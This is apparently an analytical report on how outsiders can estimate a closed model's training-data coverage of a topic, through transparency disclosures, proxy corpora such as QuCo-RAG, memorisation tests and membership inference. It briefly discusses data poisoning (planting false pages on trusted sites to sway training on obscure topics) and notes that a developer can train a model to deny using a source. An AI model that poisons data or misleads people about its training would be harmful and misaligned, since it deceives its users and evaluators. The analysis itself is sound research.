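Other leading developers publish about as much. Anthropic (2026) describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public online information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data, cleaned with methods including deduplication and classification. Google often refers readers to an earlier model. The training dataset entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) begins by naming Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model's basis, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

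These descriptions list broad kinds of source but give no shares or mention rates. Even N is uncertain. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which EU law requires, OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion text tokens, the highest band on the form, with no upper limit.

### How developers compare

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly scorecard, is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. The researchers asked 23 companies for a report on their main model as of May 2025, and seven agreed. For six others, the researchers gathered public information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. They scored all 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could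 then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Twelve of the indicators concern data acquisition, including the five largest sources of licensed data. Five concern data properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has access, and whether outsiders could recreate the dataset. Companies scored 31% on average for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, the lowest of any area.

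| Company and model | Weights | Overall score | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | open | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | closed | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | open | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | closed | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | closed | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | closed | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | closed | 35 | 8% | 0% |
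| DeepSeek, R1 | open | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | open | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | open | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | closed | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney, V7 | closed | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | closed | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and changed another 36, making several stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49.

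There are still signs of a real decline. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Scores fell most at Mistral, from 55 to 18, and Meta, from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

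A good score on data acquisition doesn't necessarily help estimate coverage. Several of the twelve indicators are about how companies pay and instruct the people who write training data, or whether users know that a company trains on their conversations. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google gets a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out. It gets none for its answer about its largest sources of usage data, which opens with a general description of the pretraining dataset.

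AI21 Labs is the clearest case. It scored 92% for disclosing how it acquired its data and 0% for disclosing data properties, so an outsider could learn most of the sources of the text but not how much text there was or how it was divided by subject area. The outsider therefore couldn't fill in any of the shares in the formula.

A developer could get a perfect score without disclosing how often its training data mentions a topic, because no indicator covers this. The closest indicator is train-test overlap, which is how much of a benchmark also appears in the training data. Measuring it requires searching the corpus for particular text, as counting mentions of a topic does. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed it.

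### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that good training data are expensive to assemble, especially when people have to write or rate the examples. Some companies also have text that rivals can't get, such as Google's data from YouTube or Meta's from Facebook and Instagram. Finally, developers run many experiments to arrive at a data mixture, and a competitor who learned the mixture could skip most of them.

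Stanford HAI singles out IBM as the only company that both describes its data in enough detail for others to recreate it and gives outside parties such as auditors access. Wan and colleagues conclude from the spread of scores that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company values it. That is only partly convincing, because IBM sells to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from, so openness helps it win customers. A company whose lead depends on its data has more to lose from disclosure.

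Wan and colleagues name continuing litigation as another incentive to say little about training data. A list of sources would show rights holders whom to sue and for what. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and even a developer that expected to win would have to pay for its defence.

Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy can also protect a company that has mishandled data. That is a poor reason for anyone but the company to accept secrecy, because if the company has used someone's work unlawfully, secrecy mostly prevents that person from finding out.

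Privacy is a better argument, but only against sharing the text itself. Training data can contain personal details, sensitive or inappropriate material and users' own conversations, and releasing them could cause irreversible harm. Bucknall and colleagues add that data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may make even a private transfer difficult. A developer could still state what share of its tokens came from user conversations without revealing what anyone wrote.

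Licence terms may also prevent a company from naming its suppliers. The contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point if it explained that a contract prohibited disclosure. They still found that only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, despite many press reports of licensing deals.

Developers can also argue that disclosure helps attackers. Someone who knew which websites a developer trusted could plant false or malicious text on them (data poisoning), and someone who knew the filtering rules could write text that passes them. A would-be bomb maker could use a list of the dangerous material left in the corpus to work out which questions to ask. The argument is strong for filtering rules and hazardous topics but weaker for large public websites, since an attacker can already guess that most developers use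 Wikipedia.

When developers keep training data secret, outsiders can't interpret what a model does. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. The drawing would be an impressive piece of reasoning if GPT-4 had worked out how to make it, but a public web page collects TikZ drawings of animals, so the model may have adapted something it had read. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what was in the training data.

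### Do the same reasons apply to topic counts?

A coverage-based estimate doesn't require the text itself. The evaluator with three bins only needs to know whether the count is under 1,000, over 100,000 or in between.

Most of the privacy objection doesn't apply to counts of passages on a topic. The number of passages about diabetes reveals nothing about any patient, although the number that mention diabetes together with a private person's name might. A developer could refuse to count private names and report every small count as "under 1,000". The evaluator would lose nothing, because "under 1,000" is all she needs to place a topic in her lowest bin.

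The copyright risk of reporting a count depends on the search term. A count for an exact sentence from a novel is evidence that the novel was in the corpus. Counts for broad topics, such as the parasite, are much safer to report because they usually don't show whose articles were in the corpus. Exceptions would include a subject that only one publisher covers, where a high count would suggest that the developer had used that publisher's archive.

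The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because counts can reveal the data mixture. Anyone who knows N and the mention rates in the parasite example can solve the formula for the archive's share:

w = (E / N − r_web) / (r_archive − r_web)

With E at 764,250, the answer is 5%. A real corpus has many more sources, but each extra topic gives another equation. A competitor with enough exact counts could try to solve for all the shares at once. The competitor would have to estimate the mention rates after filtering, so the result would be rough, and it would be much rougher if the developer reported only bins. An answer of "over 100,000" reveals only that the archive's share is above about 0.57%, though thousands of such answers combined would still reveal more. A developer could limit the number of queries or let a trusted evaluator make them under supervision.

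Counts would also help an attacker somewhat, because they show which topics have little coverage. A few hundred planted pages would make up a large part of the training data on an obscure parasite but almost none of the data on France. Attackers can already roughly judge coverage with a search engine, so the added risk is probably small for ordinary topics. For pathogens or explosives, a developer would have good reason to withhold the counts.

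None of these objections justifies withholding a rough count for an ordinary, well-known topic. They are stronger objections to releasing counts for exact phrases, private names or hazardous subjects, and to allowing unlimited queries.

### Open weights and missing counts

Downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal the counts, because the weights contain no list of the passages that produced them. Three of the five open-weight developers in the Index (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) each got only one point for data properties, for stating the size of the data. An outsider then knows N, but if N is 15 trillion, the data could still mention the parasite 15,000 times or 764,000 times.

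The developers may not have the counts either. To train on a chosen mixture, a company has to track how many tokens it takes from each source, but it doesn't need to know how many of them concern a parasite. Classifiers that screen for quality or harmful content will have labelled some documents, but those labels may not match the topics an evaluator cares about. A company that wanted counts would have to build an index. An infini-gram index takes seven bytes per token, so 15 trillion tokens would take about 105 terabytes, a modest amount of storage for a company that can train on that much text.

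The bigger difficulty is that the training corpus may not exist as one fixed collection. Wan and colleagues note that newer methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, are shifting attention away from web text. Much of the material these methods use is produced during training, so a developer can count it only if it kept a record. When a company builds one model on another, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, it also needs the records for the earlier model. If some of the synthetic data came from another company's model, the developer can count the mentions in that text but can't look up what that model was trained on.

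## Can a public collection of text stand in for the secret one?

Outsiders can't count anything in a closed model's training corpus, but they can count in a public one, called a proxy corpus, and hope the results are similar. The evaluator with three bins can sort her test questions by their counts in the proxy and measure the closed model's accuracy in each bin. If the secret corpus has five times as many passages on every topic, her bins still contain the same questions and her estimates don't change. The proxy therefore only needs to put topics in roughly the right order, even if its counts are wrong.

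### Why the order might be similar

The usual argument is that all large developers train on much the same web. In the Open Future opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that the major developers all pretrain on more or less everything publicly available. They expect honest lists of the most heavily used web domains to be nearly identical. But the piece contains no measurements, and the argument covers only the core of pretraining. The statements it quotes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models all mention data from users and third parties as well as public text.

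Kandpal and colleagues measured agreement, but only between public corpora. For each TriviaQA question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer in the Pile, ROOTS, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. They calculated rank correlations between these counts, which are 1 if the questions fall in the same order for both corpora and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations with Wikipedia were 0.87 to 0.91, and those between the other corpora were 0.94 to 0.97. OpenWebText is only about a twentieth the size of the Pile, but the two had a correlation of 0.96.

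An evaluator would lose little by using a proxy whose rank correlation with the secret corpus is 0.95. If the logarithms of the two counts follow a joint normal distribution and the proxy's errors are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, about 82% of her questions would land in the right bin. The accuracies in her three bins would be 24%, 50% and 76% instead of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the AUROC would fall from 0.77 to 0.73.

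The real agreement is probably lower. Kandpal and colleagues used the same program to find names in all five corpora, so a name it missed in one was likely to be missed in the others too. They dropped questions with no matching documents, and TriviaQA mostly asks about facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents. They also used only English text, and none of their corpora contains a developer's private data.

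Kandpal and colleagues tried a proxy for GPT-3. They took counts from OpenWebText, which was collected in a similar way to GPT-3's reported web data, and scaled them up to the size of GPT-3's corpus. This adjusts for the difference in size, but it can't correct the order in which OpenWebText ranks topics by coverage. They put the GPT-3 results in an appendix because they were unsure about the training data, the models' exact sizes and whether OpenAI had fine-tuned them.

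### How QuCo-RAG works

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves passages from Wikipedia and adds them to the prompt only when counts suggest that the model is likely to be wrong. The counts come from an infini-gram index of OLMo 2's training corpus, which has about 4 trillion tokens. A local copy of the index needs about 28 terabytes of disk space and takes about 100 hours to build on 128 processors.

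The frequency check happens before the model answers. A small program picks out the entities in the question, and the system looks up how often each one occurs in the corpus. It retrieves if

average frequency of the entities < 1,000

In that case, it searches Wikipedia with the question itself and puts the top three passages in the prompt.

The co-occurrence check happens after each sentence the model writes. A model with half a billion parameters breaks the sentence down into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The system then counts how often the subject and object of each claim appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. It retrieves if

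lowest co-occurrence count among the claims < 1

A single pair that never appears together is enough to trigger a search. The system searches for the subject and the relation, leaving out the suspect object, and the model then rewrites the sentence.

One test question asks who is the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare in the corpus, so the system searched Wikipedia first, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. It then made up a name for his mother, Anna Żuławski. His name and hers never appear together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

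### Results with the model's own corpus and with a proxy

Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, two benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. They compared it with answering from memory, retrieving once at the start, retrieving after every sentence, and four methods that retrieve when the model's probabilities or internal states suggest uncertainty. For the GPT models, they also tried the built-in web search. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. OLMo 2's corpus is the real training corpus for the first three models and a proxy for the other four.

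| Model | 2Wiki: from memory | 2Wiki: best rival | 2Wiki: QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: from memory | HotpotQA: best rival | HotpotQA: QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
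| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

QuCo-RAG came first in all 14 comparisons, but its rivals were weaker for the closed models. None of the four methods based on the model's own uncertainty could run on GPT-5-chat, because OpenAI's service doesn't give access to what they need. The best rival score for GPT-5-chat, 51.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, came from a method that retrieves once at the start.

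The lead on 2WikiMultihopQA also shrinks when partly matching answers get partial credit. It falls from 8.7 points to 3.2 for GPT-5-chat, and from 4.6 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1. Some of the gain in exact matches may therefore come from answers worded more like the reference. Consistent with this, GPT-5-chat scored lower on exact matches with its own web search than from memory, 48.3 against 50.1, but higher on partial credit, 69.8 against 67.0. On HotpotQA, the partial-credit leads are still 4.0 points for GPT-5-chat and 6.1 for GPT-4.1.

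### Do better answers mean that the counts match?

Averaged over the two benchmarks, QuCo-RAG beat answering from memory by 13.7 points for the OLMo models and 13.3 points for the others. Min and colleagues take its success on the other models as evidence that web corpora overlap enough for one to stand in for another. The system may instead depend little on what the model has read, in which case a proxy would work just as well even if its counts were quite different from the real ones. The scores measure answer quality after retrieval, and nobody outside OpenAI has compared counts from OLMo 2's training data with those from GPT-5-chat's.

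Most of the gain comes from the co-occurrence check. For OLMo-2-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, removing that check lowered the score from 32.7 to 27.6, while removing the frequency check lowered it to 30.2. If two people's names never appear together in 4 trillion tokens, a claim that one is the other's mother is probably false, whichever model makes it. The co-occurrence check can therefore catch errors without revealing anything about the model's training.

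Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, provide evidence for this explanation. They checked 700 sentences from models' answers by hand. Only 24% were correct when the subject and object never appeared together in their reference corpus, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times. They then used co-occurrence counts from a fixed copy of Wikipedia as a reward in post-training, alongside a reward for correct final answers. All six models they trained, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, improved on all five question sets. Removing the count-based reward lowered a three-billion-parameter Llama model's TriviaQA accuracy from 66% to 60%. The counts helped even though they came from Wikipedia alone, not from each model's own corpus.

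QuCo-RAG also produces better search queries than some of its rivals. For the question about the film director's mother, its rival FLARE searched for a director the model had invented and retrieved irrelevant passages. Min and colleagues removed each of their checks in turn but didn't give the rivals the same kind of query, so it isn't clear how much of QuCo-RAG's lead comes from the counts. Zhang and colleagues found that counts added little to log-probability even when they came from a model's own corpus.

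The threshold for the frequency check hardly mattered either. When Min and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 10 million, the score stayed between 32.2 and 32.7 and the number of retrievals barely changed. They see this as a sign of robustness, which it is for a retrieval system, but it also means the results can't show whether a count was right to within a factor of ten thousand. The evaluator's bins have boundaries at 1,000 and 100,000, so an error of that size could move a topic from the bottom bin to the top.

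The score was stable partly because about 750 of the 1,000 questions were already below the default threshold, so raising it could affect at most about 250. A separate run with the default settings scored 31.5 instead of 32.7, so differences of half a point mean little.

Retrieval also weakens the link between coverage and accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues found this with GPT-Neo, and *NanoKnow* (2026) confirmed it with nanochat, another model whose training text is known. A model's score with retrieval is therefore a poor measure of what it learned in training.

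The frequency check provides better evidence about coverage. With only that check, QuCo-RAG scored 27.6 on OLMo-2-7B, while always retrieving once scored 23.7 and used more retrievals. The counts also predicted how well the model answered from memory. It got about 12% of questions right when their entities appeared 50 times or fewer on average, and about 25% when they appeared more often. Min and colleagues published this breakdown only for OLMo-2-7B. Repeating it for GPT-5-chat, without retrieval, would test the proxy more directly than any score in the table.

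### What zero counts miss

The co-occurrence check misses about half of the false sentences, even with the right corpus. Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each benchmark and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The check had flagged 95 of 183 on HotpotQA and 95 of 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA. For 59% to 68% of the missed sentences, the two names appear together in the corpus, but in a different relation from the one in the model's answer.

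They then added a search for the subject, relation and object as one exact phrase. This raised detection to between 77% and 81% and the benchmark scores by just over two points, but it required 39% to 51% more retrievals. Many true claims may also have no exact match, because people word the same fact in different ways. The error analysis used only wrong answers, so it can't show how often either check flags a true sentence.

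A zero count can also be wrong. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) left out names with zero counts in the Pile and in OLMo 2's corpus, partly because a zero might mean only that the program had failed to recognise the name. QuCo-RAG searches for exact names, so it can also miss pairs that appear under aliases. When a public corpus stands in for a secret one, the secret corpus may also contain text that the public one lacks. A false zero only makes QuCo-RAG run an unnecessary search, but it could lead someone relying on a confidence estimate to reject a right answer.

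### Experiments that would separate coverage from popularity

Famous things appear often in every large corpus, and people also write about them more clearly and correct mistakes about them more quickly. Counts from a proxy corpus could therefore predict accuracy just by measuring fame. The simplest control is to run QuCo-RAG on OLMo 2 with counts from its own training data, then with counts from Wikipedia alone, and finally with the same number of retrievals at random points. QuCo-RAG wouldn't need the training data if Wikipedia's counts worked just as well, or any counts if random retrieval did.

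A second experiment would use two fully open models and choose topics that are common in one model's training corpus and rare in the other's. If coverage matters, each model should do better on the topics that are common in its own corpus. Kandpal and colleagues had suitable models in BLOOM, trained on ROOTS, and GPT-Neo, trained on the Pile. But the counts in those two corpora have a rank correlation of 0.97, which makes a proxy plausible but also means that few questions would have counts different enough to test it.

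Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment separated a fact's fame from how often it appears in the corpus, because removing a fact from a corpus doesn't make it less famous. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed model, but they could compare the model's accuracy on entities that have similar page views and very different counts in the public corpus.

He, He and colleagues (*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, 2025) tested a proxy without retrieval. They counted names in Dolma, the public training corpus of the OLMo models, and studied facts that link a famous person to an obscure one. OLMo-2-32B answered yes more often when the question started with the famous name. When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's at most 1,000, the model recognised 71% of marriages with the famous spouse first and 45% with the obscure spouse first.

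The same Dolma counts predicted this pattern in two models whose training data are undisclosed. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 74% of marriages with the more frequent name first and 55% with it second, and Qwen2.5-7B recognised 32% and 22%. The prediction failed for places that border each other, where both models did better with the obscure place first. The marriage results show that counts from a public collection can predict something about a model trained on other data. However, the names in each pair differed in frequency by a factor of at least 100, and almost any measure of fame would put names that far apart in the right order.

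### Page views, Wikidata and search hits

Counting names in trillions of tokens requires a large index, so simpler measures of popularity, such as Wikipedia page views, are appealing. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with counts in OLMo 3's 7.4-trillion-token corpus for 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products. The rank correlation averaged 0.76.

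The way the entities were chosen inflates that figure. For each type of entity, the researchers drew 5,000 at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept only the 200 with the highest counts (the common group) and the 200 with the lowest (the rare group). If page views separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would already be 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.41 within the common group and 0.10 within the rare group. Page views can therefore distinguish common entities from rare ones but hardly help to rank the rare ones.

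Mozafari and colleagues also asked OLMo models which of two entities was more popular. The 32-billion-parameter model's rankings correlated with the corpus counts at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rare entities. They conclude that the model's judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow page views, but they don't report how well the judgements correlate with page views. The correlations they do report show only that the model was a somewhat better guide to the corpus than page views were.

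Another simple measure is the number of Wikidata statements that involve an entity, which amounts to counting its links to other entries. He and colleagues compared these counts with counts in Dolma. The correlation between the logarithms was 0.29, and the rank correlation was 0.26. Under the same assumptions as before, an evaluator using a proxy with a correlation of 0.29 would get accuracies of 43%, 50% and 57% in her three bins. The AUROC would be about 0.56, not much better than guessing.

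Wikidata may not be quite as bad as this suggests, because the Dolma counts have errors too. He and colleagues added up the counts for all of an entity's names without checking what each occurrence referred to. Mozafari and colleagues point out that Wikidata lists "us" as a name for the United States, and they had GPT-4.1 remove such ambiguous names. He and colleagues also compared entities across the whole range of frequencies, not just the two extremes, so their 0.29 isn't directly comparable with the 0.76 for page views.

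Search engines can give a hit count for almost any phrase, even when the topic has no Wikipedia page. But those counts are rough estimates for the current web, and none of these studies compared them with a training corpus. Where an index of a large public corpus is available, there is little reason to use any of these measures instead.

### Where a proxy goes wrong

The evaluator's bins correct for differences between the two collections that affect all topics equally, such as size, but not for those that affect only some topics. For example, if the secret collection includes a licensed medical archive, the rare parasite could belong in the top bin rather than the middle one, and the proxy's estimate would be too low. Fitting separate bins for medical questions would help, but the archive may cover parasites far better than dentistry, so the order of topics within medicine could still be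 wrong.

If the model's developer heavily filtered text on a dangerous subject, the public corpus will give too high an estimate of coverage, which is worse for users than one that is too low. The public corpus also has its own filters. If its makers kept mainly educational pages, it will undercount celebrities and video games relative to physics.

A developer that trains on textbooks several times will also give school subjects more weight than the proxy does. User conversations and synthetic data are harder to correct for. A company with millions of users probably has a lot of text about the things people ask chatbots, and a company that generates training problems chooses their subjects.

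The most predictable gap in a public corpus is recent events. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus ends in December 2024, so an organisation founded in 2025 will have a count of zero or close to it, even if a newer model's training data mentions it often. Min and colleagues suggest updating the index regularly, but an updated proxy would have to stop at the closed model's cutoff date, or it would include text the model wasn't trained on.

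The published tests cover little of this. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA take their questions from Wikipedia, which most developers probably use, so they test the material that training corpora are most likely to share. Min and colleagues also tried biomedical questions, but only with OLMo-2-7B, using counts from that model's own corpus. The newest closed model these studies tested with a proxy is GPT-5-chat, from a family OpenAI released in August 2025. For a well-known subject that people mostly write about on the open web, a proxy count gives a reasonable guess at the subject's bin. For a specialist subject, the evaluator would need to test the closed model on questions from that field before relying on the proxy.

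## What can be inferred about the training data from the model itself?

Training leaves traces in a model, so outsiders can look for those traces instead of counting in a substitute corpus. Their access to the model limits what they can find. Some methods need only the model's replies to questions, which anyone with an account can get from a commercial model. Others need the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the weights, or the probability that the model gives to each token of a chosen text. Some methods test only for presence, meaning whether a particular text was in the training corpus. Others estimate an amount, such as the share of the corpus that was computer code. Coverage is an amount, so a presence test helps only if an evaluator can combine many results into an estimate.

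### Asking the model about its data

The simplest approach is to ask the model how much its training data contained about a topic, such as a rare parasite. The model has no list of its training documents, so its answer depends on what the corpus happened to contain about training data, much of it probably about earlier models, and on the replies its developer rewarded in post-training. If the model names Wikipedia as a source, it is probably right, but anyone could have guessed that without asking it. If it gives a figure of 40,000 documents about the parasite, that figure isn't based on a count of the corpus. A denial that a source was used is also weak evidence, because a developer can train a model to deny it.

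Asking a model to compare entities seems to work better. When Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, the resulting rankings broadly matched how often the entities appeared in the training corpus, though only weakly for rare entities. The method needs only text prompts and answers, so it could be used on any commercial model. But nobody outside the company has counts to check a closed model's rankings against, and the model may just be repeating what people write about who is famous.

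Questions about dated events can show when the training data on a subject end. An evaluator can write questions about events from each month for several subjects, such as football, court rulings and parasitology, then test the model with web search off and plot its accuracy on each subject by month. If accuracy falls sharply after March for football but five months earlier for court rulings, the legal sources may have ended earlier.

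The collapse is unlikely to be sharp. People keep writing about an event for years, so when the developer collects the data, there is less text about the most recent months than there will eventually be. Coverage of an obscure subject could therefore seem to end earlier than coverage of a popular one, even if the developer collected both on the same day. Post-training can also add later facts. An evaluator could measure these errors on OLMo 3, whose pretraining corpus ends in December 2024, before trying the method on a closed model. The method gives only a date, which can show that an organisation founded last month has almost no coverage, or where to cut off a proxy corpus, but can't distinguish 1,000 older passages about a parasite from 100,000.

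### Passages the model has memorised

When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, because coincidence isn't a plausible explanation. Failure to extract a passage is very weak evidence that it was absent. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, cite an earlier estimate that models can complete about 1% of a training dataset when given part of each sample. They also tried the hundred articles that the New York Times had filed in its lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence of near-verbatim copying. By May 2024, OpenAI's models no longer reproduced them, probably because OpenAI had added filters or more post-training, which affect what outsiders can extract without changing the pretraining data.

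Ravichander and colleagues therefore used a test in which the model has to supply only one word at a time. They used a small model, BERT, to find words in a passage that are hard to predict from their context. They then masked these words one at a time and asked the large model to fill each one in. One passage contains the phrase "you are so far from my inner circle you're basically a hexagon". Few people would guess "hexagon", so a model that supplies it has probably memorised the sentence. The researchers classed a passage as memorised if the model recovered at least two such words.

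They tested the method on about 8,000 passages from novels. Roughly half came from popular books, which they assumed the models had memorised, and half from books published in 2023, after the models' cutoff dates. In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that came from the popular books, and recall is the share of popular-book passages that the test flagged.

| Model | Masked words | Precision | Recall |
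|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | character names | 82.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | improbable words | 81.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | character names | 83.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | improbable words | 75.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | character names | 75.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | improbable words | 64.9% | 8.5% |

These precisions depend on half the passages being from popular books. GPT-4's figures for character names imply that the test also flagged about 16% of the passages from new books. If only one passage in 100 had been in the training corpus, fewer than one in 20 flagged passages would have come from it at the same error rates. The test did much worse on the newspaper articles, which the researchers compared with CNN articles from 2023. Its best precision for GPT-4 was 70%, with a recall of 14%.

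None of the three models has a public training corpus, so the labels for the novels and articles are assumptions. The researchers made one check with known data by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the questions from GPQA, a science test. The share of masked words the model recovered rose from about 7% to 85%. But fine-tuning on a small set of questions is a much stronger exposure than one document among trillions of tokens.

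The number of recovered words also depends on the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 recovered about seven times as many as the 7-billion-parameter version, so a higher score needn't mean more text on the subject. The method runs through an ordinary commercial interface. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), a study of another text-only test, describes the success of such methods as varied and attributes the difficulty to the size of training corpora and the similarity between texts inside and outside them.

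### Estimating the mixture from generated text

A model that learned from a lot of code should produce a lot of code when the prompt gives it little direction. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the data mixture. They collect text the model writes in response to neutral prompts and use a classifier to assign each piece to a domain, such as web pages, code or books. They then correct for the classifier's mistakes, which they measured on labelled text.

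Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of code as code and also mislabels 10% of web text as code. These figures are invented. If it labels 24% of the model's output as code, the true share is

(0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%

With more domains, the method solves for all the shares at once:

pⱼ = Σ πᵢ × Cᵢⱼ

Here pⱼ is the average probability the classifier gives to label j across the model's output, πᵢ is the unknown share of domain i, and Cᵢⱼ is the average probability the classifier gives to label j for text from domain i. The estimated shares are the ones that fit best, with none below zero and a total of 100%.

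Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models with documented training mixtures. They scored it by overlap accuracy, the share of the estimated mixture that matches the true one. With six broad domains, overlap accuracy was 94% to 95% for three of the four models and 79% for the fourth. It was 62% to 66% with 17 domains and about 30% with the 87 programming languages in StarCoder's training data.

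The high scores owe a lot to the dominance of web text. On OLMo-1B, someone who answered "100% web" would score 81%. On OLMo 2, which Luo and colleagues tested separately, that answer would score 95.5% and beat the method's 89.2%. The small shares are often far off:

| Model and source | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, arXiv papers | 2.30% | 0.09% |
| OLMo-1B, StackExchange posts | 2.90% | 0.08% |
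| OLMo 3, books | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| OLMo 3, Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% |

Errors of this size matter for coverage. In the parasite example, the topic moves from the middle bin to the top one when a specialist archive reaches 0.57% of the training tokens. Luo and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on data that was 5%, 10% or 20% toxic text. The estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which are in the right order but each two to three percentage points too high.

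The domains also have to look different from each other. When Luo and colleagues listed two overlapping web collections as separate domains, the score for LLaMA-7B fell from 95% to 42%. Listing parasitology separately from the rest of medicine would probably cause a similar problem.

The method needs only text, so it could run through a commercial interface, but the results might not mean much. It assumes that the mix of the model's output reflects the training mix, and Luo and colleagues warn that post-training can distort this. On OLMo-1B, writing the prompts in an expository style was enough to lower the score from 94% to 23%. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach, Data Proportion Detection, which combines the mix of generated text with a formula for how a model's performance in each domain depends on the training mixture. It also assumes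 that the generated text is informative about the training data.

### Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference, testing whether a given passage was in the training corpus, usually relies on token probabilities. Training on a passage raises the probability the model gives it, so the simplest test flags passages whose average log-probability is above a threshold. But a standard software licence will have a higher log-probability than an original poem, even if the poem was in the corpus and the licence wasn't. Some tests adjust for this by comparing the passage's log-probability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Another test, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%, because a passage that wasn't in the corpus should contain more very unlikely ones.

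Several of these tests seemed to work well at first. Researchers often took documents from before a model's cutoff date as members and later ones as non-members. The two groups differed in date as well as membership, so a program could separate them by looking for the names of recent events, without using the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues showed such classifiers could beat the best published tests on several benchmarks. When Duan and colleagues reduced the differences between the groups in 2024, the tests did little better than guessing. Ravichander and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to models making very few passes over very large datasets.

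The same problem affects one of Ravichander and colleagues' comparisons. On the novels, Min-K% with the least likely 5% of tokens had 99.5% precision and 10% recall for Llama-2-70B. Popular novels may have appeared many times in the corpus, which would make them easier to detect. But all the non-members came from 2023, so it is unclear how much of the precision came from the dates.

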